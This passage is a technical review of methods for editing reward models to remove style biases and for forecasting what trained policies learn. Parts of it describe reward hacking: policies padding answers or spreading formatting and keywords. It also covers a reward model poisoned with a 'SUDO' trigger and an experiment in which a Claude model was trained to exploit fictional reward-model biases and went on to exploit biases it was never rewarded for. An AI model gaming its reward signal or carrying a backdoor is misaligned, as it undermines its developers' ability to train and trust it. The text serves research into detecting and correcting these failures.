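CIRM had small effects on benchmarks. On the rest of RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX, or three to four more correct pairs out of roughly 2,500. On pairs where the better response is shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response is longer. CIRM avoided that trade-off mostly because it changed very little.

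CIRM had mixed results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and wrong responses. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the wrong one does in the Hard split, and both have the same style in the Normal split. On the Hard split, CIRM raised GRM's accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowered FsfairX's from 49.8% to 49.0%.

### Policies trained on the relabelled data

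Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label training data. A reward model scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. They trained two policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the chosen responses without running a reward model during training. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers to AlpacaEval prompts with its own. The table shows how often the policies won, with and without a statistical adjustment for length.

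| Policy | Labels from | Adjusted win rate, original | Adjusted, CIRM | Raw win rate, original | Raw, CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GRM | 37.5% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | FsfairX | 37.8% | 39.5% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 58.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | FsfairX | 55.3% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

CIRM did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The length penalty produced higher adjusted win rates, between 44% and 62%, but lowered the raw win rate in every case. Shinoda and colleagues point out that CIRM's results are comparable to those obtained with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On Gemma, though, the larger model's labels gave barely better results than the unedited GRM's (59.0% against 58.8%).

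A reduction in bias probably doesn't explain all of these gains. CIRM lowered the share of GRM's labels that favored the longer response from 54.9% to 51.7%, as intended. But for FsfairX, the share rose from 63.2% to 63.4%, and the labels also favored paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text slightly more often than before. Yet both policies trained on FsfairX's labels improved.

The gains may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. When Shinoda and colleagues left FsfairX's 100 exclamation-mark neurons out of the edit, Llama's adjusted win rate fell from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the 37.8% it reached with no edit. Either those 100 neurons account for the whole benefit or results vary by a couple of points from run to run. The study reports no repeated runs and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, either of which would help show which explanation is right.

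### Zeroing features for Markdown

*SteerRM* selects its units with a cleaner contrast. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold text, and a plain version of each with the same words. Published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B then converted the reward model's activations on both versions into 131,072 features per layer. For each feature, *SteerRM* averages the activation over the tokens of a text, subtracts the plain version's average from the Markdown version's, and calculates

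selection score = mean difference / (spread of the differences + ε)

The mean and the spread are first scaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature with a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1 scores about 4, while one with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.6 scores about 1 because it responds strongly to some formatted texts and not to others.

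To score a response, *SteerRM* sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero, decodes the remaining features and passes this reconstruction to the next layer. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench for six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the last row shows accuracy after subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
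|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features zeroed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Zeroing the features raised accuracy on the Hard split by an average of 7.3 points, with gains of 3.4 to 10.3 points in individual models. The loss on the Easy split isn't necessarily harmful, since the original models got some of those pairs right only because the correct answer looked better. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three splits. The edit moved the models closer to that by shrinking the gap between Easy and Hard about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5.

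Some of the remaining gap is probably due to length. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected FsfairX for length alone, its accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on Easy and rose from 50% to 80% on Hard. The splits therefore differ in length as well as in Markdown.

The method also worked on a Gemma-based model, with a gain of 5.7 points on Hard and almost no change on Normal. In a test of politeness, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 math and code pairs lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zeroing features for politeness raised it to 66.0%, a difference of ten pairs. *SteerRM* doesn't report the edited model's accuracy on the original pairs, without the added phrases.

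Switching off features selected on one reward model can damage another, even when both build on the same language model. *SteerRM* switched off the features found in Skywork in the reward model from AllenAI's Tulu 3 project. That model's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal. The edited model was more accurate when the wrong answer had the better formatting than when the right answer did, so the edit had reversed the preference for formatting instead of just removing it. The loss on Normal suggests that the edit also removed information needed to judge content.

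### Where the format features are

The published SAEs were trained on the base language model, and preference training changes the activations they have to reconstruct. *SteerRM* found that they reconstruct the reward model's activations well only in layers 0 to 9. In later layers, the reconstruction error grows by orders of magnitude and the scores become erratic, so *SteerRM* searched only the first ten layers. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, and *SteerRM* concludes that the network encodes format in its shallow layers.

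That conclusion goes beyond the layers searched. Layers 1 to 3 contain more of the top features than the other seven layers searched, but the remaining 22 layers could also contain many format features. Finding them would require SAEs trained on the reward model itself.

CIRM provides some independent support, because it searched the whole network and also found most of its style neurons in early layers. The exception was the neurons for overlap with the prompt in FsfairX. However, both methods favor units that track visible marks. One of the top features in *SteerRM*, in layer 0, responds to almost any double asterisk, and a network would be expected to detect such symbols early. A feature for something like clear organisation might appear much later and rank lower in both searches.

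### Reversing flipped preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that shift when a small change to the text makes a reward model abandon a correct preference. It uses three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o paraphrases the words with the most influence on the score, and repeats this until the ranking flips.
- A warning goes at the end of the better response and an endorsement at the end of the worse one.
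- The trigger word "SUDO" goes into the prompt of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data, so that the word reverses its preferences.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing flipped 41% of the pairs that Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked correctly, and the added phrases flipped 36%. The trigger flipped 92.5% in the poisoned model. The study treats all three changes as preserving meaning, which is questionable for the added phrases. One says that the answer "contains biased or unreliable information", and a reader who couldn't check this would have some reason to trust the answer less.

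The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the reward models' own activations. They selected the 200 features in layer 12 whose average activation rose most from the original texts to the altered ones, then reduced those features to nearly zero. They also tested a learned correction, which leaves the network unchanged and adds a weighted sum of all the SAE features to the score. They trained the weights to restore the correct ranking on altered pairs while adding little to the scores of the originals. If this correction works, the features contain the information needed to undo a flip, but they may not have caused it.

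The test pairs are those the model ranked correctly before they were altered and incorrectly afterwards, so without an edit to the model, accuracy is 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. The table shows the poisoned model's accuracy on the altered version first, then on the original.

| Edit | Paraphrase | Added phrases | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected features suppressed | 35.4% / 84.8% | 50.4% / 82.5% | 95.1% / 95.6% |
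| 200 random features suppressed | 34.8% / 86.7% | 27.0% / 83.2% | 14.1% / 95.8% |
| Average difference subtracted | 31.6% / 91.8% | 21.9% / 94.2% | 0.8% / 98.1% |
| Learned correction | 26.6% / 98.1% | 92.0% / 95.6% | 21.3% / 97.7% |

The result for the trigger is strong evidence that the selected features mediate its effect. Suppressing them restored nearly all the correct preferences, while suppressing random features restored few. Both edits slightly worsened results on the originals, by the same amount. Suppressing the selected features also worked clearly better than suppressing random ones on added phrases.

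Of roughly 158 paraphrased pairs, the selected features restored one more than the random ones. The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing spreads its effect over many features. How they built the pairs probably matters too. GPT-4o stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, so many of the pairs must be close to a tie, and almost any disturbance could flip some of them back.

The study also trained a classifier to detect altered pairs. For paraphrases of the harmlessness data on Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 94.6% accurate with SAE features and 50.9% with raw activations. The SAE version's accuracy fell to 72.5% on paraphrases by Claude. GPT-4o had rewritten the altered texts but not the originals, so the classifier had probably learned partly to recognize GPT-4o's style.

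### Controls for edits to single units

Comparing selected units with the same number of random units shows whether the choice of units matters, but ablating the two sets may not disturb the model equally. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, looked at features whose ablation had matching effects in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In most of the SAEs, these features accounted for more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size. A selected set can therefore have a larger effect because it removes more of the activation. Matching the random sets on variance would control for this, and drawing many sets would show how much their effects vary. The preference-instability study reports one result for random features, on a single reward model and dataset.

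SAE edits also need a control run in which the SAE reconstructs the activation without any change to its features. Both SAE studies replace the whole activation with a reconstruction, so later layers receive the reconstruction error along with the edit. If reconstruction alone raised accuracy by 4 points and the full edit raised it by 9, only 5 points would be due to changing the features. *SteerRM* reports that reconstructing one of the first ten layers changes a score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. Part of this change may cancel out when the model compares two responses, but *SteerRM* doesn't report accuracy with reconstruction alone.

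In the preference-instability study, reconstruction error probably caused much of the drop in accuracy. Suppressing features lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%, whichever perturbation or dataset the features came from. Suppressing the features for paraphrases of the harmlessness data lowered accuracy on math from 73.2% to 37.2% but raised it slightly on safety. The researchers had trained the SAE on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue, so it may reconstruct mathematical text poorly. Subtracting only the selected features' contributions from the activation would avoid the reconstruction error.

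A third control replaces the features with a dense direction. Both SAE studies include one, but they subtract the same vector from every text, whether or not the text has the attribute. If the later layers were linear, this would shift both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Instead, it made Skywork 20.8% accurate on Easy and 81.5% accurate on Hard, which is a strong preference for plain text. Projection removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains, and it caused far less damage when Fein and colleagues used it at the last layer. The claim in *SteerRM* that effective debiasing requires sparse features is therefore premature.

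The learned correction allows a fairer comparison between SAE features and raw activations. When *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained the same kind of correction on raw activations, it restored 74.9% of the pairs with added phrases, compared with 92.0% for SAE features. The SAE features helped, but much of the information was already available in the raw activations.

Finally, an edit should keep the reward model sensitive to qualities that users want in a response. If a user asks for a bulleted list, the response with bullets should score higher. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2's set of prompts with precise instructions fell from 61.2% to 40.0% after paraphrase-related features were suppressed, while its accuracy on safety stayed about the same. None of the three studies reports a test on prompts that explicitly ask for the style an edit suppresses. The Normal split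 of RM-Bench doesn't test this either, because both responses in each pair have the same style.

### Data, cost and side effects

The table compares the three edits. Its last column covers the suppression of features in the preference-instability study, not the learned correction.

| | CIRM | SteerRM | Preference instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed | 500, with preference labels | 500, differing only in Markdown | About 300 to 1,100 per kind of change on the harmlessness data |
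| SAE needed | None | Published, from the base model | Trained on the reward model, about 16 million tokens |
| Units edited | 1,900 or 21,500 neurons | 10 features | 200 features |
| Effect on general accuracy | Up 0.1 to 0.2 points on RewardBench | Down 1 point on RM-Bench Normal | Up 0.6 to down 25 points on RewardBench 2 |

CIRM adds almost no computation to scoring a response. *SteerRM* needs no training, but it has to run an SAE with over a billion weights in every edited layer. It also needs more data than its summary of the results suggests. *SteerRM* describes performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default of 500, yet the gain on Hard for Skywork was 1.4 points with 100 pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. The preference-instability method demands the most of the developer, who must train an SAE and already have examples of the change to be corrected.

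These results don't support a ranking of the methods. The closest comparison is on RM-Bench, where CIRM and *SteerRM* edited two versions of GRM built on the same small Gemma model. *SteerRM* raised accuracy on Hard from 39.1% to 44.8% and lowered it on Easy from 87.6% to 83.3%. CIRM raised Hard from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered Easy from 86.7% to 86.2%. But the two versions started with different accuracies, and *SteerRM* targeted Markdown alone, while CIRM tuned five attributes together on RewardBench. Only the preference-instability study measures how many flipped pairs an edit restores.

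Edits to deeper units should also have to outperform edits to the head, which take less computation. BiasReducer, which edits the head, raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split about as much as *SteerRM* did, without adding any computation per score. But the two used different reward models, and nobody seems to have tested both kinds of edit on the same one.

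## Whether the analysis predicts what a trained policy learns

Developers study reward models mostly to find out what a policy will learn from them. Editing a reward model can change the outcome. The length edit by Fein and colleagues changed which of 64 responses scored highest, and most of the policies that Shinoda and colleagues trained on CIRM's labels won more comparisons. Predicting the outcome before training is harder. Theory gives a simple forecast for small amounts of training, based on how an attribute correlates with the score in the policy's own responses, whether or not the attribute affects the score.

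### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

The KL penalty, of strength β, keeps the policy close to the starting model. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x sum to one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, base a method for predicting trained policies on this formula. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score. If β is 0.5 and one response scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

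Let t be 1/β, which measures how strongly training favors high scores, and let a be any attribute, such as length. The mean of a under the best policy is

mean of a = Σ a(y) π₀(y | x) exp(t r(x, y)) / Σ π₀(y | x) exp(t r(x, y))

where both sums run over all responses to the prompt. Differentiating an exponential with respect to t multiplies it by r, so the quotient rule gives

d(mean of a) / dt = mean of (a × r) − (mean of a) × (mean of r) = Cov(a, r)

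The attribute therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score among the policy's own responses to the prompt. At t = 0 these are the starting model's responses, so for small t

change in the mean of a ≈ Cov(a, r) / β = correlation × (SD of a) × (SD of r) / β

Suppose the lengths of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and length and score correlate at 0.3. With β = 0.5, the predicted increase in length is 0.3 × 100 × 1 / 0.5 = 60 words.

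The same formula applies to the score itself, which rises at a rate equal to its variance. Dividing the attribute's rate by the score's rate gives the change in the attribute per point of score gained, Cov(a, r) / Var(r), which can be calculated without knowing β. In the example, the policy adds 30 words per point. This version is more practical because training often stops before it reaches the optimum for its β. It also applies to best-of-N sampling. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses would add about 53 words if length and score are jointly normal.

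### An association is enough

Training can make an attribute more common even if the attribute has no effect on the score. In the toy model at the start, the score depends only on correctness, but long answers are more often correct. If a policy starts out giving each prompt's long and short answers with equal probability, the best policy at β = 1 gives the long answer 65% of the time. An analyst who changed only the length of the answers would correctly find that length has no effect on the score, but might wrongly conclude that the policy's answers won't get longer.

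Whether length raises the score or is only associated with it still matters for deciding what to do about the rise in answer length. Length itself has no effect on this score, so removing length from the score would change nothing. The longer answers are also arguably harmless, because they are longer only where that makes them more likely to be correct. If length itself raised the score, the policy would also gain by padding wrong answers.

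Conversely, an attribute with a large effect on reward won't increase at first if the policy's responses don't vary in it. The Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched rewards triple spaces, but if a policy never writes them, their covariance with reward is zero, and reweighting the policy's responses can't introduce them.

The covariance must come from responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured a pooled correlation of 0.32 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.10. With the standard deviations from the example, the pooled correlation would give a forecast of 64 words and the within-prompt correlation a forecast of 20 words.

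The forecast needs only responses and scores. What the reward model's internals can add is an account of where the covariance comes from. Since the score is w · h + b,

Cov(a, r) = w · Cov(a, h)

where Cov(a, h) is a vector with one entry for each entry of the activation. BiasReducer removes a direction of this kind from the head. If the analyst computed the direction within prompts from the policy's own responses, removing it fully would reduce the forecast change in the attribute to zero. Liu and colleagues instead computed it from ordinary preference pairs, so for any particular policy the cancellation is only approximate. A sparse autoencoder could divide the covariance further, among features, but the total would stay the same.

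### Why the forecast decays

The covariance changes as the policy moves. It would stay constant if the attribute and the score were jointly normal, but many attributes are either present or absent. For these, if nothing else differs, the optimum multiplies the odds that a response has the attribute by exp(effect / β). The table compares this exact result with the forecast for two attributes. The common one starts in 20% of responses and adds 1 point to the score, while the rare one starts in 0.1% and adds 2 points.

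| β | Common, forecast | Common, exact | Rare, forecast | Rare, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 65% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 97% | 1.1% | 96% |

The forecast is roughly right for the common attribute but badly wrong for the rare one, because the covariance is tiny until the attribute becomes more frequent and then grows quickly. A policy might train for a long time before it produces the rare attribute, since it learns only from responses it generates. But a developer who checked a few hundred responses before training could easily find no examples of an attribute that eventually appears in nearly all of the policy's responses.

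The same arithmetic shows why high accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the 2 points are an error, the reward model is wrong by only 0.002 points per response on average, yet at β = 0.2 the error determines almost everything the policy writes. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem mathematically for a small two-layer network learning a reward that depends on one hidden direction in the input. They find that only a limited range of β, which they call temperature, is suitable. Lowering β brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but also amplifies errors in the learned reward. The setting is much simpler than a language model, so the result explains how forecasts can fail but not at what β they fail in practice.

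### Format bias, from preference data to policy

Response length was an early concern in RLHF. Singhal and colleagues studied its correlation with reward in 2023, and later papers cite this work when describing policies that raise their scores by writing needlessly long responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traced two other surface attributes, bold text and lists, from the preference data through the reward model to the policy.

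Lists and bold text are both more common in preferred responses. In a dataset of votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others contained lists. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, 43% of the preferred responses and 17% of the others contained bold text.

To control the bias, Zhang and colleagues removed all responses with these formats from a preference dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the formatted response was preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding biased pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

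They then trained policies with these reward models. In the first experiment, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it on the best and worst of each five. All the resulting policies used more bold text and more lists than the original model, and the increases depended on which format the reward model favored.

The policy trained with the unbiased data also used more lists, although its reward model showed almost no preference for them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted responses from the preference data isn't enough to prevent format bias. The covariance could explain the increase if the original model's better answers contained more lists, but they don't report it. A test with 200 pairs also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a small preference for lists that the test missed could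 also have contributed.

Training that kept collecting new responses from the policy increased both formats further. Zhang and colleagues started from a less biased model and gave each method the same number of scored responses. After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

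They attribute this to online methods' ability to explore and adapt. They also reset the reference model after each round of iterative DPO, which is another likely cause. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(3r / β), the same as one round with a third of the KL penalty.

Most of these policy experiments used reward models trained with 1.4% or more biased data, so the finding that less than 1% is enough applies mainly to the reward model. Real settings can also be far outside the range where a first-order forecast works. The PPO runs began with a β of 0.01, at which the forecast in the length example would be an increase of 3,000 words.

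### A keyword that spreads because good answers contain it

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, provide the clearest evidence that an association is enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave good answers that mentioned "AI" about half the time and poor answers that didn't the other half. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and each prompt's highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a training pair for a reward model. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The pattern was similar when people did the labeling.

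When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model nevertheless learned to favor the keyword, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar matched pairs. The table shows the results when Hahm and colleagues used this reward model and others to train policies or select their responses.

| Link between "AI" and quality in the policy's responses | Reward model | Method | Responses with "AI" |
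|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Trained on this policy's responses | PPO or DPO* | 19% to 100% |
| Strong | Trained on this policy's responses | Best of 16 | 20% to 60% |
| Strong | Four existing models that disfavor "AI" | Best of 16 | Rose |
| Weak | Trained on this policy's responses | Best of 16 | 11% to 33% |
| Negligible | Trained on this policy's responses | Best of 16 | No rise |
| None built in (Qwen3-4B) | Trained on the first policy's responses | PPO | 10% to 21% |
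| None built in (Llama-3.2-3B) | Trained on the first policy's responses | PPO | 11% to 15% |

*DPO used the preference pairs directly.

The third row is the most informative. Skywork's reward model, SARM and two others all preferred the version without "AI" on matched pairs, so an analyst relying on rewriting would have expected the keyword to become rarer. It became more common because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. Removing the keyword's effect from these reward models would not have prevented the increase.

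The last two rows show that a reward model's preference for a keyword can also spread a bias on its own, since these policies had no built-in link between the keyword and quality. The preference makes reward covary with the keyword wherever responses vary in their use of it. The increases were smaller in these rows, but the models and methods differ too much to compare the two causes directly.

Three reward-modeling methods designed to resist reward hacking didn't solve the problem. Under PPO, two of them kept the share of responses containing "AI" below 70%, but the resulting policies beat the original in at most 70% of comparisons. With the third, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but every response contained "AI".

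Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the first policy to link the keyword with quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. A link this strong to an irrelevant word seems unlikely without deliberate training. Weaker links to length and formatting are plausible, because language models' most complete answers may also be longer and more structured.

### A model that exploits biases it has read about

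A policy can also exploit a bias that its own training never rewarded. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 reward-model biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents that described these biases as real research findings. They then fine-tuned it to exploit 47 of them, partly by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases.

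The model also began to exploit the five biases that this fine-tuning had left out, and new ones described in a news article in the prompt. Knowledge of the biases alone did not cause this, because after training on the documents but before the fine-tuning, the model exploited the biases about as often as the original Claude did.

The covariance forecast cannot predict this because it treats each prompt separately. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to exploit one bias can make it more likely to exploit another. An analyst who studied only the simulated reward model would have found no preference for the five remaining biases.

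The experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy, because Marks and colleagues supplied the knowledge in documents and rewarded the model for acting on it. They distinguish their model from one that only repeats the behaviors its reward model scored highly. The experiment also does not test whether analyzing a real reward model predicts a policy's behavior, because the biases were fictional and the reward model was simulated.

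Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, obtained similar results with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO and a classifier that counted how many biases a response exploited. Fine-tuning only on high-scoring responses generalized less well to the unused biases. They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the policy exploited several unrelated biases. The feature may not cause the behavior, since they did not ablate it and in the original Llama model it responds mainly to technical and scientific text.

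### Predicting a policy from other policies

*PoEM* avoids the first-order approximation by using policies that developers have already trained from the same starting model. For each existing policy πₖ, it computes the log-ratio

φₖ(x, y) = log πₖ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

At the optimum, this equals rₖ(x, y) / β minus a constant for the prompt, so each policy reveals the reward that shaped it. If a new reward is the weighted sum α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …, its best policy is proportional to

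π₀(y | x) × exp(α₁φ₁(x, y) + α₂φ₂(x, y) + …)

To find the weights, Hamidieh and colleagues score a small set of responses with the new reward, subtract each prompt's average score and regress the results on the log-ratios. They then use these weights to combine the policies' next-token probabilities and sample responses from the combination. An analyst can measure any attribute in these responses without training the new policy.

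They checked the predictions against policies they trained. For rewards that combined mathematical accuracy with response length, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. The best single existing policy was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

*PoEM* also predicted the result of training on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that rewards triple spaces. Its predicted policy, based on five policies trained on smaller Skywork reward models, matched the trained policy's gain in score and was closer to that policy than the policy from a second training run was. Predictions based on policies trained on other developers' reward models recovered less of the gain.

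The method uses a measure called coverage to indicate when to trust its predictions. Coverage is the share of the new reward's within-prompt variance that the log-ratios explain on unseen responses. Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as failed if it recovers less than half the gain in score and is no closer to the trained policy than the starting model is. Of the predictions with high coverage, 3 of 23 failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. Coverage is not always reliable, since some predictions with coverage near zero still recovered more than half the gain.

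When Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 policies on different rewards, the changes in the policies' probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. What a policy learns therefore seems to depend partly on which changes are easy for the starting model, which limits what any analysis of a reward model alone can predict. Two reward models that differ in an analyst's tests may still produce similar policies.

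*PoEM* uses no information from inside the reward model. Most of its language-model tests used policies with 0.6 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects, and they expect it to miss exploits too rare to appear in the scored responses, like the rare attribute in the table.

### Working backward from the policy

IR³, the method of Beigi and colleagues, starts from a trained policy and infers the reward that would explain its behavior. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and four from the starting model. They train a network to score the responses so that

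P(response i came from the trained policy) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₀) + … + exp(R₄))

where Rᵢ is the network's score for response i. By the formula for the optimum, the trained policy gives a response more probability than the starting model does when its reward is high, so these scores should track the original reward.

In a test with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case. GPT-4 also compared new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards with the original policies. It preferred the new policies' responses in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

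The new policies were less similar to the originals than this suggests. In one comparison, the new policy recovered 94% of the gain in the original reward, but its KL divergence from the original policy was 0.024, still about half the starting model's 0.046.

IR³ describes what a policy has already learned, so it can't give a warning before training. Identifying the features responsible for reward hacking also requires about 100 to 500 labeled examples of it, so the developer must already know what to look for. IR³ would be more useful for checking earlier forecasts. An analyst could list the attributes a reward model appears to favor, train a policy, and see whether the reconstructed reward contains the same ones. Beigi and colleagues compared only the scores, not the attributes.

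### Forecasting from internals

The distortion index in Nadaf's library is meant to provide a warning before training. The analyst lists several dimensions of quality and a set of evaluation probes, and the index is high for dimensions where the probes are poor at detecting differences. The underlying theory predicts that a policy will neglect or exploit those dimensions.

Nadaf has proposed a test but not run it. A developer would leave one dimension out of the evaluation when training a reward model, compute the index, train a policy with PPO and check whether quality falls in that dimension. The derivation above gives a reason to doubt that it would, because poor coverage alone doesn't make quality decline. If responses that are good in the missing dimension also tend to score highly, quality in that dimension should improve at first, just as length rose in the toy model.

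Nadaf also asks whether editing a reward model to stop favoring verbosity would produce a less verbose policy. Liu and colleagues have since found that it can. Their edits to the reward head reduced unnecessary verbosity in two policies, which confirms the direction of the change, but they did not forecast its size. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on reward models with known biases, as did Hahm and colleagues, and Hamidieh and colleagues compared predicted policies with trained ones. None of these studies recorded a forecast from a reward model's internals before training and then checked it.

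Such a forecast would have to outperform the covariance, which an analyst can compute from a few hundred scored responses without examining the model's internals. Internals seem most likely to help with attributes too rare to appear in those responses. If a feature strongly raised the score but was almost never active on the starting policy's responses, the covariance would be close to zero. An analyst who noticed the feature could still predict that the attribute would spread later in training. Testing this would require several training runs, because the policy might never write the responses that activate the feature. It would also require policies trained on other reward models, to rule out changes that occur regardless of the reward.
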